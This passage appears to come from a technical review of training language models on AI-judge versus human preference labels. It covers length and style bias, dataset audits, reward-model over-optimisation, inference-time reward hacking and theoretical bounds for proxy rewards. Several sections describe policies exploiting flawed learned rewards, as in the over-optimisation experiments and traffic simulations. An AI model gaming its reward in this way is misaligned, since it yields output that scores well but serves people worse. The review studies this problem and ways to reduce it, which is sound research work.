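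Shuffling the responses cannot remove a preference for long answers, because length is a property of the response. In Lee and colleagues' summarisation experiment, summaries averaged 132 characters from the reference policy, 164 from the policy trained on AI labels and 161 from the policy trained on human labels. People preferred the AI-trained policy's summaries to the reference policy's 71% of the time, but only an estimated 59% after adjusting for length. For the human-trained policy, the rate fell from 73% to 61%. Length therefore accounted for more than half of each policy's lead over an even split. Switching to human labels would hardly have reduced this effect, because they encouraged longer summaries almost as strongly as AI labels did.

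Learned reward models can acquire the same bias. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes how a model can learn to reward length, an agreeable tone or flattery when these happen to be common among the preferred responses in its training data. Liu and colleagues report results on RM-Bench, a test that pairs right answers with wrong ones and varies their style. The 70-billion-parameter reward model Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B chose correctly 92.2% of the time when the right answer had the more elaborate style, but 47.8% of the time when the wrong answer did, which is slightly worse than guessing.

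An AI judge may also favour text that resembles its own. GPT-4 was one of the 17 models that wrote responses for UltraFeedback. Each prompt went to four of these models, drawn at random, so GPT-4 scored its own writing on about 24% of prompts, or roughly 15,000. The scores alone can't show whether its high marks there came from bias or from better answers.

Cui and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that GPT-4 does not simply favour models trained on its own scores. They trained a model using a reward model based largely on GPT-4's scores, then compared its answers with those of older OpenAI models. On the same 266 pairs, the trained model won 64.3% of the time according to people, 67.3% according to GPT-4 and 76.1% according to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Simple favouritism should have made GPT-4's figure the highest.

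The judges disagreed widely on individual prompt sets, which the averages do not show. On prompts from UltraChat, one of the AI-written sets, people gave the trained model a win rate of 46%, against 61% from GPT-4 and 74% from Claude. On another set, Evol-Instruct, people gave it a higher win rate than either AI judge did. On both sets, the two AI judges' win rates were closer to each other than to the people's. Combining several AI judges to cancel out their individual biases may therefore leave the biases they share.

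### Human and AI labels on the same comparisons

The main experiment in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* is much closer to the formal model than UltraFeedback is. Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 relabel existing human-labelled comparisons of summaries and dialogue, so only the judge differed. They then trained a reward model on each set of labels, used each reward model to train a small policy, and asked people to rate the results.

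For summaries and helpful dialogue, the AI judge first wrote out its reasoning. On all three tasks, Lee and colleagues used the probabilities it gave to answering "1" or "2" as the label, for example 60:40. Such a label contains more information than one person's vote because it also records how close the decision was.

| Measure | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the reference policy | 71% | 73% |
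| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the reference policy | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. In direct comparisons, people chose the AI-trained policy over the human-trained one 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful dialogue. On harmlessness, the AI-trained policy did significantly better than the human-trained one, and both improved on the reference policy's 64%.

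Lee and colleagues estimated that, at 2023 prices, an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label cost $0.67. AI labels have since become much cheaper.

The two policies did equally well even though the reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately. On summaries, the reward model trained on human labels predicted 79.3% of new human choices, and the one trained on AI labels predicted 74.2%. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 76.0% and 67.8%. Lee and colleagues also compared two sets of instructions for the AI judge. The simpler set produced a reward model that predicted 77.9% of human choices, compared with 74.2% for the more detailed set. Yet people preferred the policy trained with the detailed instructions 59% of the time. A developer who selected labels by the reward model's accuracy in predicting human choices would have picked the worse policy.

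Training on human and AI labels together did no better than training on human labels alone. The resulting policy beat the reference policy 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, which is not a significant difference. Combining the two sets probably had little to add because each led to an equally good policy on its own. The experiment did not test the more common situation, in which AI labels greatly outnumber human ones.

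These results are good evidence that an AI judge can replace ordinary annotators on everyday tasks, but much weaker evidence that it can replace a doctor, because experts neither supplied labels nor rated the results. Lee and colleagues recommend treating trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

A 2026 review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, still cites the experiment as evidence that AI labels can match human ones on summarisation and dialogue. It treats how the AI judge's bias affects later training as an open question. Djuhera and colleagues describe a 2024 comparison by Ivison and colleagues in which AI-labelled datasets did better than human-labelled ones. Ivison and colleagues compared whole datasets, so differences in the prompts and responses may explain part of the result.

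### An audit of five datasets

Djuhera and colleagues examined how often the "chosen" response really is the better one in five popular preference datasets. These were UltraFeedback; TuluDPO, the largest, with about 273,000 comparisons; ORPO, a mixture of filtered public data; Code-Preference-Pairs, which covers programming; and HelpSteer, whose labels come from human ratings.

The researchers scored both responses in each pair with a separate reward model, FsfairX, and counted the label as confirmed if the chosen response scored higher. In four of the datasets, only 70–80% of labels were confirmed. The rate was higher in the programming dataset, probably because its creators had deliberately put bugs into the rejected answers, which makes the better response easier to recognise.

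This does not mean that 20–30% of the labels are wrong, because the reward model makes mistakes too. Suppose a label is right with probability q, the reward model is right with probability a, and their errors are independent. They then agree with probability

qa + (1 − q)(1 − a)

If a reward model agrees with 75% of the labels and is right 80% of the time, about 8% of the labels are wrong. If it is right 90% of the time, about 19% are wrong. These estimates assume that the reward model's errors are independent of the errors in the labels, which may not be true. FsfairX was trained partly on UltraFeedback, so it could repeat GPT-4's mistakes and confirm labels that people would reject. A developer would need human labels on a random sample of pairs to measure these shared errors and correct for them statistically.

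The human-labelled HelpSteer did no better than the datasets with AI labels. The two responses in its pairs often have similar ratings, so small differences decide many of the labels. Djuhera and colleagues found pairs in UltraFeedback where GPT-4 had given both responses the same score, so the choice of winner was arbitrary.

They then removed the unconfirmed pairs and trained models on the rest with DPO. The table gives the average score of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 14 benchmarks. Before preference training, the model averaged 50.09.

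| Dataset | All pairs | Confirmed pairs only |
|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 53.96 | 54.94 |
| ORPO | 52.09 | 52.96 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.39 | 52.85 |
| HelpSteer | 50.44 | 51.36 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.16 | 50.62 |

Filtering UltraFeedback more than doubled the benefit of preference training, from 1.3 points to 2.8. Filtering also improved all five datasets with a second model, Qwen. One of the benchmarks, TruthfulQA, is also a source of UltraFeedback's prompts, but filtering still adds about 1.2 points on the other 13. Most of the benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or programming and have answer keys, so they are much less informative about whether a model follows a particular judge's preferences.

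Djuhera and colleagues also combined the five datasets into UltraMix. They selected pairs by prompt quality and reward model scores, then added more examples of tasks that this selection had left scarce. UltraMix has 190,000 comparisons, 30% fewer than TuluDPO, but it gave better average results on all eight models they tested. The Llama model scored 56.04 with UltraMix. It scored 51.74, less than with unfiltered TuluDPO, when they built the mixture by checking only that the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one. Removing doubtful labels improved each dataset separately, but a good mixture also needed clear prompts and a suitable balance of tasks.

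Another study seems to support the opposite selection. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, used a DPO-trained model to calculate the reward difference between the winner and the loser in each pair. They kept the roughly 10% of pairs where the winner's advantage was smallest. These can include pairs in which the model scores the loser higher, the kind that Djuhera and colleagues removed. Across four datasets, including UltraFeedback, models trained on the selected pairs beat those trained on all the data in more than 67.5% of cases.

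Both findings can be true. A model may disagree with a label because the label is wrong, or because the label is right about a difficult case that the model could learn from. The model's score doesn't show which is the case, but a careful human judge can often tell.

### Human labels that guide AI judges

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI used careful human judgements in this way to clean up 40 million comparisons gathered from more than 40 public sources. They then trained a series of reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2, on the 26 million that passed their checks.

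The first stage had eight rounds and covered about a million comparisons. Human annotators labelled a small "gold" set under strict rules. They had to look up factual claims with a search engine and have an AI model run any code, but they made the final decision. AI judges labelled a larger "silver" set. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones.

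The researchers used the model's results on the gold comparisons to choose what the AI judges labelled next. For each gold comparison the model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar comparisons from the unchecked data. If the model gave the correct winner a probability p above one half, they retrieved 8(1 − p), rounded up, which is four comparisons for p = 0.6 and one for p = 0.9. The AI judges were shown similar human-labelled examples when they labelled the retrieved comparisons.

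The second stage processed tens of millions of comparisons without further human work. If the first-stage reward model's prediction matched an existing label, the researchers kept the label. Otherwise, they used the AI judges to choose the label, again guided by human-labelled examples. They also trained a second reward model on only the human-verified data and used it to further check the original labels.

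This procedure avoids the problem with pooling described earlier, because the gold labels can test the reward model, show where it is weak and provide examples for the AI judges, no matter how many silver labels there are.

The team's experiments suggest that adding more comparisons without checking them helps very little. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons produced no improvement over the initial reward model. If the labels had contained only random errors, that much extra data should have helped, unless it only repeated what the model had already learned. Adding checked comparisons kept improving the results. Training on about 290,000 of them, 1.8% of that early version, was enough for a model with eight billion parameters to beat the previous best open reward model, which had 70 billion.

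The models improved further when the researchers swapped the winners and losers in the comparisons they had discarded and added these comparisons to the training data. Most of the discarded labels were probably wrong, since swapping labels that are right half the time would achieve nothing.

Liu and colleagues also compared human and AI checking in the first round. Filtering new data with AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to the AI-only gain.

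The benefit of human checking depended heavily on how people did it. Annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the score by 0.4 points, which could be chance, since the batches of data in the experiment differed by up to 0.6 points. Notes on the task and on what a good answer should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, with search engines and other tools, raised it to 3.2. Quick human judgments were therefore little better than AI labels. The larger gains came from careful checking, which takes time and makes each label more expensive.

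The best Skywork model averaged 88.6% on seven tests of reward models. The previous best open model averaged 73.8%, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model used as a judge, averaged 70.4%. Scores also depended on the starting model. With the same 26 million comparisons, a Llama model averaged 85.8% and a Qwen model of about the same size averaged 79.3%. All the competing models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the comparison doesn't cover the reward models of late 2026.

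Style also misled the new model much less. On RM-Bench, it chose correctly on 93.5% of the pairs where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, and on 97.6% of the pairs where the right answer did. Its lowest score on the seven tests was 79.8%, on the one that measures agreement with real people's preferences. People disagree with each other on that test, which limits any model's score.

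## Experiments with an artificial true judge: too few labels or the wrong labels

Measuring how preference training goes wrong is hard with human judges, because they disagree with one another and a researcher who wants to follow a policy's quality throughout training has to pay for new judgements at every step. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided both problems by using a reward model as the true judge. They could score any response with it at almost no cost, and so compare a policy's apparent quality with its true quality.

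### A reward model as the true judge

Every model in these experiments was an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family. The true, or "gold", judge was the InstructGPT project's 6-billion-parameter reward model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to InstructGPT prompts, always choosing the response it scored higher. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They call the smaller models proxies, but not in the sense of a cheaper judge, since these models learned from the true judge's own labels.

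Finally, Gao and colleagues optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a learned reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the learned model selects the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training updates the policy to increase its score from the learned model. In both cases they recorded the gold score and the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000.

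### Scores that rise and then fall

At first the learned score and the gold score rose together. With more optimisation the learned score kept climbing while the gold score levelled off and fell, a pattern known as over-optimisation. Two short formulas fit the gold score well. If D is the square root of the KL divergence, they are

best-of-n: gold score = D · (α − γ · D)

reinforcement learning: gold score = D · (α − γ · log D)

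The constant α describes the early gains, and γ describes how fast the learned model's errors reduce them. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at D = α/(2γ), and at twice that distance the policy is no better than when it started. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain, since it has an infinite slope at D = 0. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence to get the same effect, about ten times as much by Lambert's estimate, so the same KL limit won't work for both methods.

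One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten responses, a learned model with 12 million parameters scored "A sponge" highest, and the gold model gave that answer 0.48. Out of 100, the learned model's top choice was an answer about a tornado. It scored this answer almost four times as high as the sponge, while the gold model gave it −0.34. Out of 30,000, its top choice was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The gold model evidently judges riddles poorly, and its preferences count as true in these experiments only because the researchers defined them that way.

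Noise in the learned scores would explain disappointing gains but not the fall in gold score. Suppose that a learned score equals the gold score plus an independent error, and that the gold score and the error are normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing responses with high learned scores then selects equally for quality and for errors that raise the score. On average, the gold score rises by only half as much as the learned score, but it keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the training data. For example, if the longer answer was better in every labelled pair, a reward model trained on those correct labels may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

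A KL penalty did not prevent over-optimisation in these experiments. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier, although Gao and colleagues suspect that other training settings could change this result. Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise and fall with methods such as DPO.

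### Correct labels, but too few of them

Gao and colleagues' experiments took every comparison from the true process G† and used no second reward r̃, so the failures came from what the reward models did not learn from correct labels. Network size was part of the reason, since larger reward models trained on the same 90,000 comparisons reached higher gold scores. The number of labels accounted for the rest. With the reward model fixed at 12 million parameters, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation.

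Reward models trained on very small datasets did little better than guessing. A model that guesses has a loss (the average of −log of the probability it gives to the recorded winner) of log 2, or 0.693. After training on 2,000 comparisons, the average loss across model sizes was 0.686. Training four times on the same 2,000 lowered it to 0.684 and left the gold score unchanged, while a single pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and improved the gold score substantially. Larger models did not need noticeably fewer labels to improve on guessing, though Gao and colleagues mention that some of OpenAI's other findings contradicted this.

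At the earlier estimate of $135 per usable comparison by doctors, 2,000 comparisons would cost $270,000. Today's reward models start from much better language models and may well learn something from that many. But a developer who buys only a few hundred expert labels and trains on nothing else may still have too few.

Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the value of collecting labels in rounds. If a developer covers the same total distance D in k equal steps and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one, the final gold score rises by γ · D · log k. They calculated this gain rather than measuring it, and assumed that α and γ stay the same from round to round. The result is consistent with Meta's practice of labelling the newest model's responses before training further.

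### Repetitions with noisy labels and larger datasets

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with open models and varied the number and quality of labels. Their gold judge was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. The learned models had only 44 million parameters and were trained on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with either clean labels or 25% random label noise. They trained four models in each setting and used them to choose among up to 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

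Over-optimisation appeared even with clean labels, but it was more pronounced with noisy labels and in models trained on fewer comparisons. Some runs did not follow the usual curve. In some of these the gold score fell from the start, so the unoptimised policy was the best one, and in others it fell or stayed flat before rising late. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that when a model is trained on a large dataset its errors may appear early, which would explain an immediate decline, but they did not test this. Because the networks were small and each setting had four runs, the experiment gives stronger evidence that noise worsens over-optimisation than it gives for any exact relation between the number of labels and the peak.

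The same paper also proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the number of candidates n at which the true score is highest. It calculates n from a sample of responses with both learned and true scores, so a developer who uses it must keep some of the true judge's time for scoring responses after the reward model is finished.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) showed the effect of the number of labels more clearly in a larger study, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and learned models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each learned model. For the smallest model, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99% of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in √M explained 80%.

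The same curve fitted almost as well when Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed about a third of them. For the smallest model, though, neither √(log M) nor plain log M fitted clearly better. Both grow very slowly. If the peak gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing the number of labels 500-fold, the full range of the experiment, would raise it by only 40%. Each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. Some of the improvement must therefore have come from training on more kinds of question.

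The theory behind the curve treats the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A label then says nothing about responses outside the pair, so a policy can only gain by choosing well among the responses that appear in the data. There are at most 2M of these, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number grows. Aouad and colleagues prove that

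gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The developer should therefore let K grow with the logarithm of the number of labels. Ten times as many labels justify only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence.

### Estimation error and mismatch error

Real reward models do generalise from one response to another, and most theory assumes that they do so in a very simple way. In Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, d known features of a prompt and response determine the reward. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the learner only has to find the d weights. In a language model, the features would be the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. The paper states that with n comparisons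 from the true judge, fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives an error of at most

C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / n )

with probability at least 1 − δ, where C is a constant. The error here is a root-mean-square average over the comparisons in the data, and for each comparison it measures how far the estimated difference between the two rewards is from the true one. Leaving out the constant and the small term with δ gives an estimation error of about √(d/n), so halving it takes four times as many labels.

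A cheaper judge adds a second error. Let b be the root-mean-square gap between the reward differences under r̃ and those under r†, over the same comparisons. With m proxy labels, the learner has an estimation error of √(d/m) around the proxy reward, which is itself a distance b from the true one. The estimation error leans in no particular direction on average, so the squares add:

error from n true labels ≈ √(d/n)

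error from m proxy labels ≈ √(d/m + b²)

More proxy labels shrink d/m towards zero but leave b unchanged. In the limit, this is the case of unlimited proxy data described at the start. The experiments with gold models concern only the first formula, because their mismatch was zero. Random label noise, as in Khalaf and colleagues' noisy runs, mostly makes each label less informative, so it has a similar effect to reducing n.

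### How many true labels beat unlimited proxy labels

Unlimited proxy labels give an error of b, and n true labels give √(d/n). The proxy labels are therefore better as long as √(d/n) is greater than b, or

n < d / b²

With 100 features and a mismatch of 0.2, the two are equal at 100/0.04 = 2,500 true labels. A mismatch of 0.2 is mild. If the true judge would choose two responses equally often, a proxy judge with this mismatch would prefer one of them 55% of the time.

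| Mismatch b | Break-even with 100 features | Break-even with 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 0.2 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 4,000 |

The break-even point is also an upper limit on how many true labels a set of proxy labels can replace, however large the set. In the example with 100 features and b = 0.2, the limit is 2,500 true labels; 2,500 proxy labels give the same error as 1,250 true ones, and 25,000 give the same error as about 2,270. Halving the mismatch quadruples the limit, so a developer who already has tens of thousands of proxy labels gains more from a better proxy judge than from more proxy labels.

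For the length-loving judge in the three-response example, the formula gives a break-even point of just one label. This judge's reward differences are wrong by 2 for A and B and by 1 for each of the other two pairs, so b² is (4 + 1 + 1)/3 = 2. Only two of the differences are independent, so d is also 2. The formula isn't accurate for numbers this small, but the low break-even point explains why 1,000 true labels did so much better in that example than any number of proxy labels.

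### What the break-even calculation leaves out

The break-even point depends heavily on the constant C. A comparison is most informative about the weights when its two responses are equally good, and even then the usual large-sample calculation gives an error of 2√(d/n). This multiplies the break-even point by four, from 2,500 to 10,000. The $500,000 contract in the earlier example yielded about 3,700 usable labels from doctors, which is between these two figures. The formula is therefore more useful for showing how the break-even point depends on d and b than for deciding on a purchase.

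A developer also doesn't know d or b. The last hidden layer of a large model has thousands of features, and with d = 4,000 and b = 0.2 the break-even point rises to 100,000 labels. In practice only some of the features may matter to the judge, and training usually changes the features as well as the weights. Estimating b takes the same kind of audit with true labels as checking a proxy for bias. The formula also predicts steady improvement from the first label, but Gao and colleagues' models learned almost nothing from 2,000 labels.

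More seriously, both errors can miss mistakes about the responses that the trained policy chooses, because they are averages over the comparisons in the data and optimisation can move the policy towards responses that rarely appear there. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove that this can harm a policy even when every label comes from the true judge. For any number of labels above one, they construct a case in which a policy that always takes the response with the highest estimated reward falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 on average. This happens because some responses with few labels receive too high an estimate by chance.

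The proposed remedy, pessimism, lowers the estimated reward of responses that the data cover poorly. If the data cover the best responses well enough, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks at the rate √(d/n). Proxy labels have the same weakness, since an average mismatch of 0.2 could hide a much larger mismatch on a rare but dangerous type of question.

The calculation also compares the two datasets as if the developer had to choose one. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues had earlier proved bounds for classifiers trained on a weighted mixture of a large inaccurate dataset and a small accurate one, and a mixture can do better than either dataset alone.

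### A guarantee from the correlation between two rewards

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, address the danger of moving away from the data directly. They suppose that the proxy reward and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ over responses from the reference policy, and allow them to differ by any amount on responses that the reference policy rarely writes. For any policy π that writes only responses the reference policy could also write, they prove that

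true gain / σ† ≥ (1/ρ) · [ proxy gain / σ̃ − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ]

Each gain is the increase in average reward over the reference policy, and σ† and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under that policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far π has moved from the reference policy π₀, and is the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) − 1 over responses sampled from π.

The proof first rescales both rewards to have mean zero and variance one under the reference policy, then subtracts ρ times the true reward from the proxy reward. The remainder is the part of the proxy reward that the true reward does not account for, and its variance is 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from π₀ to π can't raise the average of this remainder by more than its standard deviation times √χ². Any proxy gain above that amount must come from the true reward.

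In the three-response example, the length-preferring judge's rewards have a correlation of 0.5 with the true rewards. The policy trained on that judge's labels with β = 1 has a χ² of 0.53. The bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.12, and the actual gain is 0.15. If the policy puts all its probability on B, the response the proxy judge scores highest, the bound and the actual gain both fall to zero. The reversed judge has a correlation of −1, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

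A developer can train on the bound by maximising the proxy reward minus a penalty of σ̃ · √(1 − ρ²) · √χ². A better proxy needs a lighter penalty, but the factor √(1 − ρ²) falls slowly, from 0.87 at a correlation of 0.5 to 0.44 at 0.9. The chi-squared penalty is much larger than the KL penalty for responses that the reference policy would almost never write. If π makes a response 1,000 times likelier than π₀ does, that response contributes log 1,000, or about 7, to the average that defines the KL divergence, and 999 to the average that defines χ².

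Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty on a language model, with a large reward model as the true judge and a smaller one as the reward to optimise. The reference policy had a true score of 16.37. Training without a penalty reduced it to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and with the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties was smaller than the spread between repeated runs with the KL penalty. Both penalties did more to prevent a fall in the true score than to raise it above the reference policy's. Gao and colleagues, in contrast, found that a KL penalty only stopped training earlier, although stopping earlier can also prevent such a fall.

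The remaining tests used simulations in which the proxy reward measured a different goal from the true reward. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true aim was short journeys. Without a penalty, the trained cars blocked the slip roads so that traffic on the motorway could move freely. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy prioritised saving money on insulin and the true reward measured the patient's health. The best chi-squared penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the diabetes simulation, but only 16% in a pandemic simulation. Actions in these simulations affect what happens later, so the most successful penalties compared the situations that the policies reached as well as their choices in each one.

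These results somewhat overstate how well the method would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty weight that gave the best true reward. A developer without access to the true reward would have to calculate the weight from ρ or check several policies with the true judge. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that enough optimisation could exploit the large reward model that served as the artificial judge, so they did not train a language model directly on its scores as a comparison.

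The bound can also guarantee no improvement. For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never above zero for any policy. Training on the bound then does no harm but may bring no benefit. Even in favourable cases, a weak proxy can guarantee little improvement. In units of σ†, the bound is at most 0.27 · √χ² at a correlation of 0.5 and 0.63 · √χ² at 0.9.

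Learning a reward from too few true labels or from the wrong judge lowers ρ, and the bound does not distinguish between the two. In either case the developer has to estimate ρ. If doctors could score responses numerically, 100 scored responses would be enough to estimate a correlation of 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.08. Comparisons show only which response a doctor preferred, so estimating ρ from them takes more labels and a model of how the doctors choose.

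## A student doctor's labels and an experienced doctor's

A correlation between two rewards measures how closely they agree on average, but it doesn't capture the pattern of their disagreements. That pattern can matter more, because a developer can correct a judge who is wrong in a predictable way. Zhu and colleagues formalize this idea in a theorem that gives conditions under which a large set of proxy labels reduces the number of true labels a developer needs.

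In a medical example, a 25-year-old PhD student and a 23-year-old master's student both wake up with headaches, and a 40-year-old teacher has a fever, nausea and back pain. A student doctor blames the headaches on stress and prescribes painkillers. An experienced doctor knows that a headache after lying down can be a sign of a brain tumour, and orders a blood test. For the teacher, one doctor recommends rest, a healthy diet and exercise, and the other orders an electrocardiogram. The doctors disagree about every patient, but both group the two students together and the teacher separately.

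### Four conditions

The conditions apply to policies and not to individual labels. The policy π† is the optimal one for the experienced doctor's reward r†, and π̃ is the optimal one for the student's reward r̃. Each prompt x is a message from a patient. The version of the paper from December 2024 has four conditions, and the first is that the two policies have the same level sets:

π†(·|x₁) = π†(·|x₂) if and only if π̃(·|x₁) = π̃(·|x₂)

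If either doctor would give two patients the same advice, the other must also give those two patients the same advice, though it may differ from the first doctor's. Zhu and colleagues think a student doctor could meet this condition, because basic medical training teaches which details of a complaint matter. They would not expect it of crowd workers with no medical background, who may not notice that the time of day matters.

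The second condition is image inclusion. If π(X) stands for all the response distributions that a policy gives to any prompt, then

π†(X) ⊆ π̃(X)

Any advice the experienced doctor would give must be advice the student would give to some patient, even if to the wrong one. A student who has learned the standard treatments but often misapplies them can meet this condition, but a crowd worker who has never heard of an electrocardiogram probably can't.

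The third condition is technical and depends more on the subject than on the judge. The space of all distributions over texts is enormous. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰ possible ten-word texts, and a distribution needs a probability for each. Zhu and colleagues assume that the student's policy uses only a small part of this space, which a list of D numbers can describe. Formally, a decoder φ turns each point of a set V into a response distribution:

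φ: V → distributions over responses, with π̃(X) ⊆ φ(V)

V is a simple shape with D + 1 corners, such as a line segment for D = 1 or a triangle for D = 2. Different points in V must give different distributions. Nearby points must give similar distributions, and similar distributions must come from nearby points. Zhu and colleagues expect medical advice to need fewer dimensions than general conversation, because sensible medical answers are a small subset of all texts.

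The last condition is Lipschitz continuity, which limits how fast one quantity can change when another does. It needs a distance between response distributions, and Zhu and colleagues use the largest difference in log-probability, d(p, q) = β · max |log(p(y)/q(y))|. For some constant L and all pairs of prompts,

d(π†(·|x₁), π†(·|x₂)) ≤ L · d(π̃(·|x₁), π̃(·|x₂))

If the student treats two patients almost alike, the experienced doctor can't treat them very differently. Suppose the right doses for three patients are 100, 150 and 200 milligrams, and a cautious student prescribes 80, 120 and 160. The student is wrong every time, but from one patient to another, the right dose changes by 1.25 times as much as the student's.

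Zhu and colleagues do not expect crowd workers on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, or adversarial raters, to meet the Lipschitz condition. A crude adversary might still meet it, because someone who always recommends the treatment the patient does not need is as informative as a good doctor once the developer discovers the rule. A cleverer adversary would give urgent and harmless cases the same answer, and no correction based on that answer could tell the cases apart.

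### Three conditions at the conference

Zhu and colleagues presented the work at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2025. Their slides list three conditions instead of four: image inclusion, the low-dimensional encoding and the Lipschitz inequality, which also replaces the condition on shared level sets.

The inequality implies half of the condition it replaces. If the student gives two patients exactly the same advice, the distance on the right is zero, so the distance on the left is also zero and the experienced doctor gives them the same advice. The reverse no longer has to hold, so the student may make distinctions that the experienced doctor ignores. For example, a student might recommend exercise to office workers with tension headaches and rest to builders, while the experienced doctor gives both groups the same advice. The old condition excluded this student, although someone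 who knows which distinctions to ignore could easily correct the advice. The proof in the 2024 paper doesn't use the dropped half of the condition, so it still works without it.

The inequality also suits language models better, because a real model almost never gives exactly the same distribution to two differently worded prompts. If no two prompts share a distribution under either policy, the level sets match automatically, even for a crowd worker. Only the constant L then indicates whether the proxy notices what the true judge notices, and it is very large for a careless proxy.

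Zhu and colleagues' example satisfies the conditions only because of the patients they chose. A fourth patient might have headaches in the afternoon, and the experienced doctor would probably accept stress as the cause and prescribe painkillers. A student doctor who blames stress for all headaches would treat the morning and afternoon patients alike, but the experienced doctor would not, so both versions of the conditions would fail. For the conditions to hold, the student must give at least slightly different advice for morning headaches, even if that advice is wrong.

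### From the conditions to an adapter

The conditions allow a developer to build the true policy out of parts of the proxy policy. Start with the student's policy. Any point in V is a weighted average of the corners of V, with weights that are at least zero and add up to one. Put the corners into the columns of a matrix Θ̃. An encoder τ̃ reads the prompt and returns the weights, the matrix turns the weights into a point of V, and the decoder turns that point into a response distribution:

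π̃(·|x) = φ̃( Θ̃ · τ̃(x) )

The next step uses shared level sets. All the patients who receive a particular response distribution from the student also receive a single one from the experienced doctor. There is therefore a function g that takes the student's distribution and returns the experienced doctor's, without looking at the patient again:

π†(·|x) = g( π̃(·|x) )

By image inclusion, the decoder can also produce whatever g returns. The correction can therefore take place inside V. Decode a point to get the student's distribution, apply g, and reverse the decoder to get a new point. Each of these three steps is Lipschitz, so their combination is as well. The last step of the proof expresses the same correction in terms of the weights, as a function h that takes one list of weights and returns another:

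π†(·|x) = φ̃( Θ̃ · h(τ̃(x)) )

The function h is the adapter, and everything else in the formula comes from the student's policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that an adapter exists for any suitable choice of encoder, matrix and decoder, which is useful because training could produce any of many equivalent combinations of the three.

With D = 1, V has two corners whose weights add up to one, so a single number describes each response distribution. Let that number be the weight on the corner for ordering tests, where the other corner is for sending the patient home. The encoder might give 0.2 to a morning headache and 0.6 to a fever with back pain, because that is how worried the student is about each. If the experienced doctor's policy corresponds to 0.8 and 0.7, then h(0.2) = 0.8 and h(0.6) = 0.7. The adapter h is a curve on the unit interval, so learning it takes far less information than learning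 medicine from scratch.

### Training in two stages

This suggests training in two stages. In the first, the developer builds a policy from an encoder, a matrix and a decoder, and trains all three with the DPO loss on the proxy labels. In the second, the developer freezes all three, inserts an adapter between the encoder and the matrix, and trains the adapter with the DPO loss on the true labels.

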